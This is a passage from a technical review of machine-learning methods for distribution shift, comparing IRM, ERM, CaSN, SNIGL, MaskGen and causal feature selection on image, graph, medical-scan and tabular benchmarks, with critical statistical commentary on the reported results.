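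They also tried choosing the settings with labelled data from the test environment, which they do not consider a valid way to compare methods. IRM then averaged 69.2% and ERM 68.9%. IRM's lead came entirely from the coloured digits, where it scored 70.2% against ERM's 58.5%. On the other six datasets together, IRM was 1.8 percentage points behind.

This may be because, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out, the environment changes how the image relates to the label in the coloured digits, but probably changes only which images occur in the other datasets. Most of DomainBed is therefore closer to covariate shift, where discarding unstable but informative features has less benefit.

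Later comparisons and the 2026 assessment by Kostin and colleagues agree with the 2020 finding. In Vuong and colleagues' 2025 results, IRM and four other invariance or alignment methods averaged 61.6% to 62.6% on five of the datasets, below ERM's 63.3%. The weight-averaging method SWAD showed the clearest improvement over ERM on DomainBed, scoring 66.9%.

### CaSN on PACS and VLCS

Yang and colleagues tested the basic version of CaSN and the two versions with an added invariance penalty, CaSN(mmd) and CaSN(irm).

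| Method | PACS, average | PACS, worst environment | VLCS, average | VLCS, worst environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.3% | 77.5% | 64.3% |
| CaSN | 86.0% | 80.2% | 77.2% | 64.8% |
| CaSN(mmd) | 85.5% | 80.2% | 78.1% | 65.9% |
| CaSN(irm) | 83.5% | 77.9% | 78.2% | 65.7% |

CaSN(mmd)'s worst-environment accuracy on PACS was 80.2%, on sketches, the same as basic CaSN's. Yang and colleagues list it as 81.4%, which is its accuracy on cartoons.

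CaSN's average lead over ERM on PACS is 0.5 points. If the errors in the four environments are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.4 points, so the lead could easily be chance. Its 0.9-point lead in the worst environment could just as easily be chance, because the standard error there is about 1.2 points. The largest lead in the table is 1.6 points, for CaSN(mmd) in the worst VLCS environment, which is about one and a half standard errors. These standard errors are rough because Yang and colleagues ran each setting only twice.

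The comparison also favours CaSN in several ways. CaSN had 40 random draws of settings, while the other methods' results came from DomainBed, which allows 20. Three versions of CaSN were tested, which makes the best one more likely to beat ERM by luck, and a different version had the best average on each dataset. The comparison leaves out CORAL, a DomainBed method that matches the means and covariances of the features across environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report 86.0% for it on PACS, the same as CaSN. On VLCS, IRM (78.5%) and the alignment method DANN (78.6%) had higher averages than any version of CaSN.

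The differences within single environments are larger, but their direction varies. Basic CaSN beat ERM by 2.4 points on the paintings in PACS and lost by 3.2 points on one of the photograph collections in VLCS, and both differences exceed three standard errors. The method seems to change what a network learns, but these results give no reason to expect the change to help in a new environment.

### Alignment, weight averaging and compression

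Vuong and colleagues also tested their subspace alignment method, which aligns environments only within groups of inputs with similar predicted labels. The table shows its accuracy on five DomainBed datasets, with and without SWAD.

| Dataset | ERM | Subspace alignment | SWAD | Subspace alignment and SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5% | 76.4% | 79.1% | 79.4% |
| PACS | 85.5% | 86.3% | 88.1% | 88.7% |
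| Office-Home | 66.5% | 66.4% | 70.6% | 72.1% |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1% | 49.5% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| DomainNet | 40.9% | 44.5% | 46.5% | 47.6% |
| Average | 63.3% | 64.6% | 66.9% | 67.9% |

Vuong and colleagues print 73.5% for ERM on VLCS, but this appears to be a misprint. That figure would make ERM's average 62.5%, not the 63.3% they report. The reported average fits 77.5%, which is the figure in Yang and colleagues' table and close to the 77.4% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report. At 77.5%, ERM was 1.1 points ahead of subspace alignment on VLCS, and the two were level on Office-Home, although Vuong and colleagues state that subspace alignment outperforms every baseline on every dataset.

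Almost all of the average gain comes from Terra Incognita, a set of camera-trap photographs, and DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six styles. Vuong and colleagues give no standard errors, but in DomainBed the standard errors for ERM on these datasets were only 0.4 and 0.2 points, so gains of more than three points are probably real.

The DomainNet result fits their theory best. DANN, which aligns whole environments, scored 38.3% there, below ERM, while subspace alignment scored 44.5%. But unlike DANN, subspace alignment also trains the network to cluster its representations around reference points, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of aligning within groups.

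SWAD raised ERM's average by 3.6 points, and adding subspace alignment raised it by one more point. Adding IRM's penalty to SWAD lowered the average to 65.4%. Averaging the predictions of several networks trained with subspace alignment and SWAD gave the best result, 68.6%. Vuong and colleagues suggest that averaging preserves more invariant information, but they did not measure this.

They also varied the weight of a compression penalty on PACS.

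| Weight of the penalty | Paintings | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.8% | 82.4% | 97.7% | 82.6% |
| 10 | 87.9% | 82.2% | 97.2% | 78.5% |
| 100 | 85.6% | 75.9% | 97.5% | 44.1% |

Strong compression hardly affected accuracy on photographs but nearly halved it on sketches. The compressed network may have kept simple cues such as texture, which are enough to recognise an object in a photograph or painting but are missing from a sketch. Such cues would be sufficient but unnecessary, like visible cat feet. The accuracies also fit another explanation, that compression removed parts of the shape information that only sketches require.

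### Necessary and sufficient subgraphs

In a graph benchmark, the input is a network of nodes and links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and the model classifies the whole graph. *Unifying Invariant and Variant Features for Graph Out-of-Distribution* proposes SNIGL for this task. SNIGL addresses both conflicts described at the start. It uses PNS to look for invariant subgraphs that are complete causes of the label, then adds unstable subgraphs that are informative in the test environment.

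Using an example with "house" and "grid" shapes, the paper argues that a model that puts too much weight on training accuracy picks subgraphs that occur only in houses but not in all of them, while one that puts too much weight on alignment picks subgraphs that all houses share but some grids also contain. Yang and colleagues also link accuracy with sufficiency and invariance with necessity, and they too rely on an example.

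To find complete causes, SNIGL maximises a lower bound on PNS. For an invariant subgraph c and a label y, the bound is

PNS ≥ [P(y | c) − P(y)] / [1 − P(c)],

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. This is the lower bound of Tian and Pearl, p₁ − p₀, in another form. The label's overall frequency P(y) is a weighted average of p₁ and p₀, so the numerator equals (1 − P(c)) × (p₁ − p₀). For the pointy ears in the earlier table, the formula gives (0.5 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, as before.

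This bound avoids one weakness of CaSN, whose result depends on the contrasting value that a second network supplies. SNIGL compares c with all the alternatives together, weighted by how often each occurs.

The stated reason for adding unstable subgraphs is that some labels have no necessary and sufficient invariant subgraph. In the example, "house" has one but "grid" does not. But this is not a problem when there are only two classes. If a shape is present in every house and in no grid, its absence is necessary and sufficient for "grid", so a classifier needs nothing else. The argument is stronger when there are many classes, or when no class has such a subgraph.

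The second part of SNIGL applies Stable Feature Boosting's approach to graphs, using unlabelled graphs from the test environment to relearn how the unstable subgraphs relate to the label. The paper assumes that these subgraphs are effects of the label, which is the case this approach suits.

SNIGL outperformed earlier methods on six public benchmarks. Unlike ordinary domain generalisation methods, it learns from unlabelled test graphs, so its lead over them cannot be attributed to PNS alone.

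### MaskGen

Diaz and colleagues also combine stable and unstable features, but they use no data from the test environment. Their task is segmentation, in which a model labels each point of a three-dimensional scan with the organ, vessel or tumour it belongs to. They argue that a model given both kinds of feature will rely too much on the unstable ones, and they designed their method, MaskGen, to prevent this.

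1. A frozen network called anatomix, which its developers trained entirely on synthetic data, turns the scan into a set of feature maps. These are meant to look similar whatever scanner or type of imaging produced the scan.
2. The method stacks the feature maps on top of the original scan, as extra channels.
3. During training, it hides each channel at random with probability r, usually between 25% and 75%.
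4. An ordinary segmentation network learns from what remains. In use, it receives all the channels.

Diaz and colleagues explain why masking works by analysing a simpler version that hides either the scan, all the feature maps or nothing. The training loss is a weighted sum of the losses in these three cases. A network that ignores the feature maps can only guess when the scan is hidden, so it can lower its loss by starting to use the maps. They prove that training cannot converge to such a network, provided that learning to use the feature maps alone does not conflict with learning to use both inputs.

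This result shows only that the network will not ignore the stable features completely, not how much it will rely on them. Unlike the simplified version, the actual method hides each channel independently. With r = 0.5 and 16 feature maps, for example, the scan is hidden half the time, but all the feature maps are hidden together only once in 65,536 cases. Masking therefore pushes the network towards the stable features much more than towards the scan.

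Diaz and colleagues tested MaskGen on six datasets. The table shows Dice scores, which measure the overlap between the predicted and true regions, with 100 for a perfect match. GIN+IPA, the strongest competitor overall, alters the appearance of the training scans with random filters.

| Dataset | Shift from training to test | ERM | GIN+IPA | Stable Feature Boosting | MaskGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
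| AMOS, abdominal organs | CT to MRI | 57.4 | 66.5 | 63.6 | 67.5 |
| BraTS, brain tumours | Three kinds of MRI to a fourth | 38.9 | 44.7 | 38.8 | 46.2 |
| TopCoW, brain vessels | CT to MRI | 24.6 | 37.6 | 41.0 | 47.8 |
| HVSMR, hearts | Mild or moderate to severe disease | 63.6 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| PanDG, pancreas | Different MRI phase and sites | 25.3 | 50.3 | 30.4 | 46.0 |
| Prostate | Different sites | 83.0 | 84.1 | 85.4 | 84.7 |

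MaskGen beat ERM on every dataset, by 1.7 to 23.2 points. Compared with GIN+IPA, it scored 10 points higher on TopCoW and 4 points lower on PanDG. The other differences were at most 1.5 points and within the standard errors. On BraTS, GIN+IPA increased training time by about 450%, compared with 26% for MaskGen.

MaskGen's advantage was larger when only five scans were available for training. In that setting, it scored 53.4 on AMOS, compared with 37.8 for the next-best method and 5.4 for ERM. It also led by 11 points on the prostate scans and by 7 on TopCoW.

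### Why MaskGen works

MaskGen's gains could come from masking, from the stable features or from using a pretrained network. Diaz and colleagues ran several comparisons that help separate these explanations. The first uses the same validation data they used to choose the masking rate.

| Dataset | Stable features only | Both inputs, no masking | Both inputs, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMOS | 64.4 | 65.1 | 66.6 |
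| BraTS | 41.3 | 41.7 | 47.2 |
| TopCoW | 51.7 | 49.0 | 51.0 |
| HVSMR | 62.5 | 61.7 | 63.5 |
| PanDG | 54.7 | 51.8 | 60.6 |
| Prostate | 83.7 | 84.5 | 87.2 |

Without masking, adding the original scan to the stable features improved results on three datasets and worsened them on three. With half the channels masked, the combination beat the unmasked version on all six datasets and the stable features alone on five. Networks trained without masking depended heavily on the scan. On several datasets, hiding it after training reduced their scores sharply, while hiding the feature maps had a smaller effect.

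Validation scores on PanDG poorly predict performance under the shift. MaskGen scored 60.6 on the validation data but only 46.0 on the test data. MixUp, which trains on mixtures of scans and uses no stable features, scored 60.0 and 26.7 respectively. The rise in validation score from 54.7 to 60.6 is therefore weak evidence about whether the original scan helps in the test environment.

The test data allow a better comparison for masking. Diaz and colleagues adapted the unmasked version to unlabelled test scans by making its predictions more confident. It still scored lower than MaskGen on all six datasets, with the largest difference on PanDG (35.7 against 46.0). They report no test scores for the stable features alone, so only the validation data support the main prediction of their theory, that adding unstable features improves performance in any environment.

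Masking can also help without any stable features. When Diaz and colleagues randomly dropped channels inside a network given only the scan, its score on AMOS rose from 57.4 to 67.0, almost as high as MaskGen's. On TopCoW, the same technique scored only 33.0, against MaskGen's 47.8. The stable features appear to matter a great deal for the brain vessels in TopCoW and very little for the abdominal organs in AMOS.

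Pretraining alone does not explain the gains either. When Diaz and colleagues continued training anatomix on each dataset instead of freezing it, the model did worse than ERM on four of the six datasets, including TopCoW, where it scored 17.3. Ordinary training may have made its features unstable, but network size may also matter, since anatomix is much smaller than the network MaskGen trains.

MaskGen outscored Stable Feature Boosting on five of the six datasets, even though Stable Feature Boosting adapts to unlabelled test scans. One likely reason is that Stable Feature Boosting requires the stable and unstable features to be independent given the label, and here they are not. Anatomix computes the stable features from the same scan that serves as the unstable input. If a blurred edge causes an error in the stable predictor, it will probably cause one in the unstable predictor at the same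 place, and the correction for errors in the provisional labels will be wrong.

The feature maps in MaskGen are computed from the scan, so they cannot add information to it. They can only make the stable information easier for the network to find and use.

### Accuracy and the features behind it

Models that rely on different incomplete features can get the same score, as with pointy ears and visible feet in the earlier table. A model that relies on ears produces false positives, while one that relies on feet misses cats. Reporting the two kinds of error separately would distinguish these models, but a model that relied on the background could have the same error counts as either one. Identifying the feature a model relies on requires changing that feature while holding the rest of the image fixed, as in the constructed experiments.

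A low score is also hard to interpret when nobody knows the highest attainable score. For the noisy coloured digits, shape gives the right answer 75% of the time, so a model that scores 60% could clearly do better. No such figure exists for recognising sketches after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask whether modern ERM is already as good as possible on these datasets or just as bad as the alternatives.

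A benchmark score does not confirm that features are stable, even when researchers chose them for stability, as Diaz and colleagues did. They checked anatomix by comparing its features for the same brains under two kinds of MRI, and found them similar. This is good evidence of stability when only the imaging changes, but weaker evidence for a shift from mild to severe heart disease, where the anatomy itself changes and the same features may no longer indicate the same structure.

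## Tests on tabular data from real populations

Every feature in survey answers or hospital records has a name, such as age or occupation, so people can judge whether it causes the outcome. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used such data to test whether models that rely on causes transfer better. Their 16 prediction tasks covered health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen came from TableShift, an existing benchmark. Its developers chose how to divide people into environments but did not construct the differences between them. The table shows five of the tasks.

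| Outcome to predict | Test environment | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | People without a high-school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting in a presidential election | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Diabetes | People who do not identify as white | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Death in hospital | Medicare patients | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

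Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research and, for two tasks, the advice of a medical practitioner:

- A causal feature almost certainly affects the outcome, and the outcome is unlikely to affect it.
- The arguably causal features include all the causal ones, plus those that plausibly affect the outcome even if the outcome may also affect them.
- An anti-causal feature is almost certainly an effect of the outcome and not a cause.

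For diabetes, the causal features are education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can lead to weight gain. High blood pressure is anti-causal. The strict rule for causal features leaves out a lot. For income, it keeps age, sex, race and place of birth but drops education and occupation, because income can influence both.

For each feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained tree ensembles (which combine many decision trees), several kinds of neural network and methods designed for distribution shift. They tuned each method over 50 trials and kept the version with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. The main comparison involved training 42,000 models.

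### Accuracy inside and outside the training environments

In all 16 tasks, up to the margin of error, models with every feature had the highest accuracy in both the training and test environments, and models with the arguably causal features did at least as well as those with only the strict causal ones. In seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the most common label.

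Using only the causal features did not make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, models that used only these features lost significantly more accuracy in the test environment than models with all features. Models with only causal features lost less only when predicting death in hospital, where they simply predicted the most common label.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) tried to explain these results in *When Shift Happens*. The overall accuracies in the table come from their conference presentation, *When Shifts Happen*, and cover the same three kinds of feature set. XGBoost is a tree ensemble, and the other four rows are neural networks with different training objectives.

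| Method | Training: causal | Training: arguably causal | Training: all | New: causal | New: arguably causal | New: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 81.2% | 84.8% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary network | 80.5% | 81.9% | 83.6% | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| GroupDRO | 80.9% | 83.8% | 78.4% | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 67.9% | 68.2% | 71.2% | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 54.4% | 62.3% | 59.7% | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

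With XGBoost, using all features instead of only the causal ones raised accuracy in new environments by 7.1 percentage points. Adding the arguably causal features accounted for 6.8 of those points. The remaining features added only 0.3 points, and they slightly lowered accuracy for three of the five methods. The results are therefore strong evidence against using only a narrow selection of causes, but weak evidence for adding features that are clearly not causes.

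Nastl and Hardt give more direct evidence that such features can help. In the five tasks with anti-causal features, these features alone predicted no better than a constant guess in training and sometimes did very badly in the test environment. Yet adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved test accuracy in all five. Other non-causal features also helped, such as political opinions for predicting who votes and state of residence for predicting high blood pressure.

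IRM and four other methods that look for causes or invariance automatically never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features in the eight tasks with enough training environments to use them. Invariant causal prediction returned no features in five of six tasks. Another algorithm identified the number of weeks a person had worked as a cause of unemployment, although it is more plausibly a consequence.

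### Were the causal features stable?

The sorting depends on judgement, so Nastl and Hardt checked how much errors could matter. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal sets, and tried 500 random subsets in each of 14 tasks. Subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly. Removing the feature for the skill that the question tested raised accuracy at other schools. The skill is plainly a cause of the answer, but the mix of skills differed greatly between schools. These checks cover only a small share of the possible subsets, since the 23 features in the income task alone have about eight million.

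Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that many of the supposedly causal features in Nastl and Hardt's study were unstable. In the income task, race and place of birth were among the features whose relation to the outcome changed most between environments, while many non-causal features hardly changed. Nastl and Hardt measured these changes only after choosing the features. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the study did not test the claim that causal predictors generalise better, because its assumptions did not hold.

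They attribute the instability to mistakes in the sorting or to unmeasured factors that influence both feature and outcome. Even without either problem, a genuine cause's relation to the outcome can change when other causes become more or less common. For example, the relation between place of birth and income could change because occupations differ between regions. The measurements covered one feature at a time, so they don't show whether a whole set of causes was stable. But a set that omits education and occupation is probably incomplete, so it isn't guaranteed to be invariant.

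Reddy and colleagues blame hidden factors that influence both the features and the outcome and whose distribution differs between environments. Suppose income rises with age within each of three states, but the states with older residents are poorer. A model trained on the pooled data may then learn that income falls with age. In a simulation of this kind, ordinary regression, IRM, VREx and GroupDRO all got the direction of the relationship wrong. Adding summary statistics of the feature in each environment, such as its mean, corrected the direction, and adding a feature informative about the hidden factor improved the predictions further. Hidden factors could also explain why state of residence helps predict high blood pressure, since it reflects social and economic conditions that the other features miss.

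However, a theorem in the presentation by Reddy and colleagues is too strong. It implies that, when a hidden factor influences both feature and outcome and one of these causes the other, the feature carries as much information about the outcome in the pooled data as it does within each environment. Suppose everyone in one state has both the feature and the outcome, and nobody in another state has either. The feature then carries no information about the outcome within either state but predicts it perfectly in the pooled data. The simulation supports using such features even without this theorem.

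### Mild shifts and worst cases

Another objection is that the shifts were too mild for causal selection to pay. Machlanski and colleagues illustrate it with the equation

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r stands for the other features, and s is 1 in training. If s stays at 1, a model with all features predicts better. If s changes to −1, a model with x alone does. When x and r are independent, the two models are equally good at s = 0.5, so the relation between r and y has to lose more than half its strength before dropping r helps. The equation is an odd illustration of causality, because r helps to determine y just as x does. It shows the advantage of stable features over unstable ones, whether or not they are causes.

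Nastl and Hardt reached a similar conclusion in their own simulations, where causal features did best only when the shift was strong and affected only the anti-causal features. Salaudeen (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, accordingly looks for benchmarks in which misleading correlations reverse or become much weaker outside the training data.

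The strength of the shifts in the 16 tasks is hard to judge. The measure of concept shift that Nastl and Hardt report ranges from 0.01 for lead in children's blood to 47 billion for the length of a stay in intensive care. The highest values belong mostly to tasks with thousands of features, so they probably reflect the number and scale of the features as well as the shift.

The tests also measure average accuracy, whereas the theoretical case for invariant features concerns accuracy in the worst environment. In the diabetes task, the test environment combines several racial groups, so a model could score well overall and badly in one of them. Nastl and Hardt doubt that the assumptions of the worst-case theorem hold in data like these, though they do not dispute the theorem itself. The features may not include every cause, and the process that produces the outcome may change. If so, selecting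 the causal features offers no guarantee in the worst case either.

### Two stable sets for skin cancer

Nastl and Hardt's models had no labelled data from the test environment. Kostin and colleagues study supervised domain adaptation, where a few labelled cases from that environment are available, and ask how many are needed to choose well between feature sets.

Kostin and colleagues' skin-cancer example has two causes, X₁ and X₂, and two symptoms, X₃ and X₄. In its numerical version, Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, each symptom equals Y plus its own noise, and every noise term has variance 1. Between the two populations, X₁, X₂ and X₃ shift by t, while X₄ keeps the same relation to Y. The researchers compare models trained in the first population on different features. The table gives the mean squared error of four such models in the second population.

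| Features | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cause, X₁ | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 18.00 |
| Both causes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both causes and the unshifted symptom | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four features | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 2.11 |

The two invariant sets described earlier are the causes alone and the causes with the unshifted symptom. Adding the symptom to the causes halves the error. A single cause is not invariant, because a model that uses only that cause misses the shift in the other. Invariant causal prediction would return this incomplete set if the training environments differed only in X₁.

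The best choice of features depends on t, the size of the shift. A model with all four features is best when the shift is small, and it beats a model with only the two causes until t reaches about 2.4. Someone who knows the causal graph but not t therefore cannot tell which model to use, but a few labelled cases from the second population can help.

### Selecting and combining the candidates

Kostin and colleagues start from a collection of candidate feature sets. The collection can be small if people know which mechanisms might have shifted, or include every subset if they know nothing. The procedure then works as follows:

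1. Train one linear model for each candidate set on the plentiful data from the original environment. Always include the model with all features.
2. Split the labelled cases from the new environment in half, and train another model on the first half alone. Discard every candidate whose predictions differ from this model's by more than its own likely error. If no candidate remains, use the model trained on the new cases.
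3. On the second half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average that favours those with lower error.
4. Discard the candidates whose predictions are too far from the average, and compute a new average. Repeat until no more drop out, and use the final average. If a round would discard all of them, use the one closest to the average.

The second step protects against negative transfer, in which data from the original environment make predictions worse than training on the new cases alone.

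A simpler method is to pick the candidate with the lowest error on the new cases. With M candidates and n cases, the bound on this method's extra error is about √(log M / n), while the bound for averaging is about log M / n. Ignoring constants, these bounds are 0.32 and 0.10 for 512 candidates and 60 cases.

### How many labels are enough

Under the main theorem, the procedure can match the best candidate if the others are worse by more than about log M / n, where M is the number of candidates left after the second step. This also requires enough data from the original environment, a best candidate that is close to the best possible linear model, and a minimum number of labelled cases. That minimum grows with the number of features but does not depend on how accurate the final model needs to be. By contrast, training on the new cases alone takes about d/ε cases to get within ε of the best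 error, where d is the number of features.

Kostin and colleagues also prove that, for two candidates, no method can do much better. If the candidates' errors differ by Δ and n is below a constant times 1/Δ, any method that must pick one will sometimes do as badly as the worse one, however much data it has from the original environment. Methods that may combine the candidates still risk an extra error of at least Δ/8. Whether the number of cases must also grow with log M remains open. Missing a gap too small to detect does little harm, because the worse candidate's error is only Δ higher.

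Large shifts make the choice easier. In linear models where the shift is added to the variables, the error of an unstable set grows with t², while the error of a stable set stays constant. In the skin-cancer example, the errors of the full four-feature set and the best stable set differ by 0.08 at t = 1.5 and by 1.6 at t = 4. Under the theory, the choice therefore takes about 20 times as many labels at t = 1.5 as at t = 4, apart from the fixed minimum.

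In simulations of this example, the procedure used all the features when the shift was small and switched to the best stable set when the shift was large. At medium shifts, its error with four labelled cases was higher than that of the stable set, especially when there were many candidates. With eight cases, this excess error was much smaller.

### Experiments with a light tunnel and human cells

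Kostin and colleagues tested the procedure on physical and biological measurements, not on human populations. The first experiment used a light tunnel, a device with a controllable lamp, polarising filters and sensors. The task was to predict one sensor reading from eight other variables. The training data came from three environments with 10,000 measurements each, and the new environment came from an intervention that caused a strong shift.

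The ordinary model with all features had the highest error in the new environment, followed by anchor regression and then invariant causal prediction. The new procedure had a low error even with few labels, and with more labels it also did better than picking the candidate with the lowest error. The results are averages over 50 runs, with 6,000 test measurements.

In another experiment, models predicted the lamp's brightness from photographs taken inside the tunnel, using features from the pretrained network CLIP. The 21 candidates came from three training methods (ERM, IRM and GroupDRO), each applied to the seven possible combinations of three environments. When trained on all three environments, the methods produced nearly identical models, all with high error in the new environment. The procedure matched whichever was better, the best candidate or a model trained only on labels from the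 new environment. Picking the candidate with the lowest error sometimes did worse than training on those labels alone.

The biological data record the activity of ten genes in human cells, in environments where researchers had suppressed different genes. The task was to predict one gene's activity from the other nine, with 5 to 60 labelled cases from the new environment. Invariant causal prediction rejected every subset of genes, probably because of hidden influences and nonlinear relations. The candidates were therefore all 512 subsets. Since this choice uses no causal knowledge, any advantage in this experiment comes from using the new labels well.

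Both the light-tunnel regression and the gene experiment used new environments with particularly strong shifts, where the theory predicts the largest gains. The thresholds for discarding candidates came from a rule of thumb that worked well in practice but does not guarantee that the theorem's conditions hold.

### The size of real shifts

Together, the two studies suggest that selecting causes helps when the relation between the non-causal features and the outcome changes a lot, and that this relation has often changed too little between real populations for selection to help. XGBoost with all features lost about 8 percentage points of accuracy in new environments, so the differences between populations were not trivial. But models with only the strict causal features lost 11 points, so dropping the other features gave no protection.

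Nastl and Hardt describe a case where the relation between asthma and risk of death could reverse. Hospitals routinely sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, and the treatment lowered their risk of death below that of other patients. A model trained on these patients' records would treat asthma as a sign of low risk and might recommend home care, where asthma is dangerous. In another example, a hospital changed its record system in 2008, and models trained on the raw measurements became much less accurate. Models that used measurements experts had grouped into clinical concepts lost little accuracy.

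A small labelled sample from the new population can show which situation applies. Suppose two models have accuracies of 77% and 70%, like XGBoost with all features and with only the causal ones, and disagree on a fifth of cases. With about 160 labelled cases, the gap would be twice its standard error. The 0.3-point gap between all features and the arguably causal ones would require roughly 25,000 labelled cases if the models disagreed on one case in 20, but choosing the wrong model would lower accuracy by only 0.3 points.
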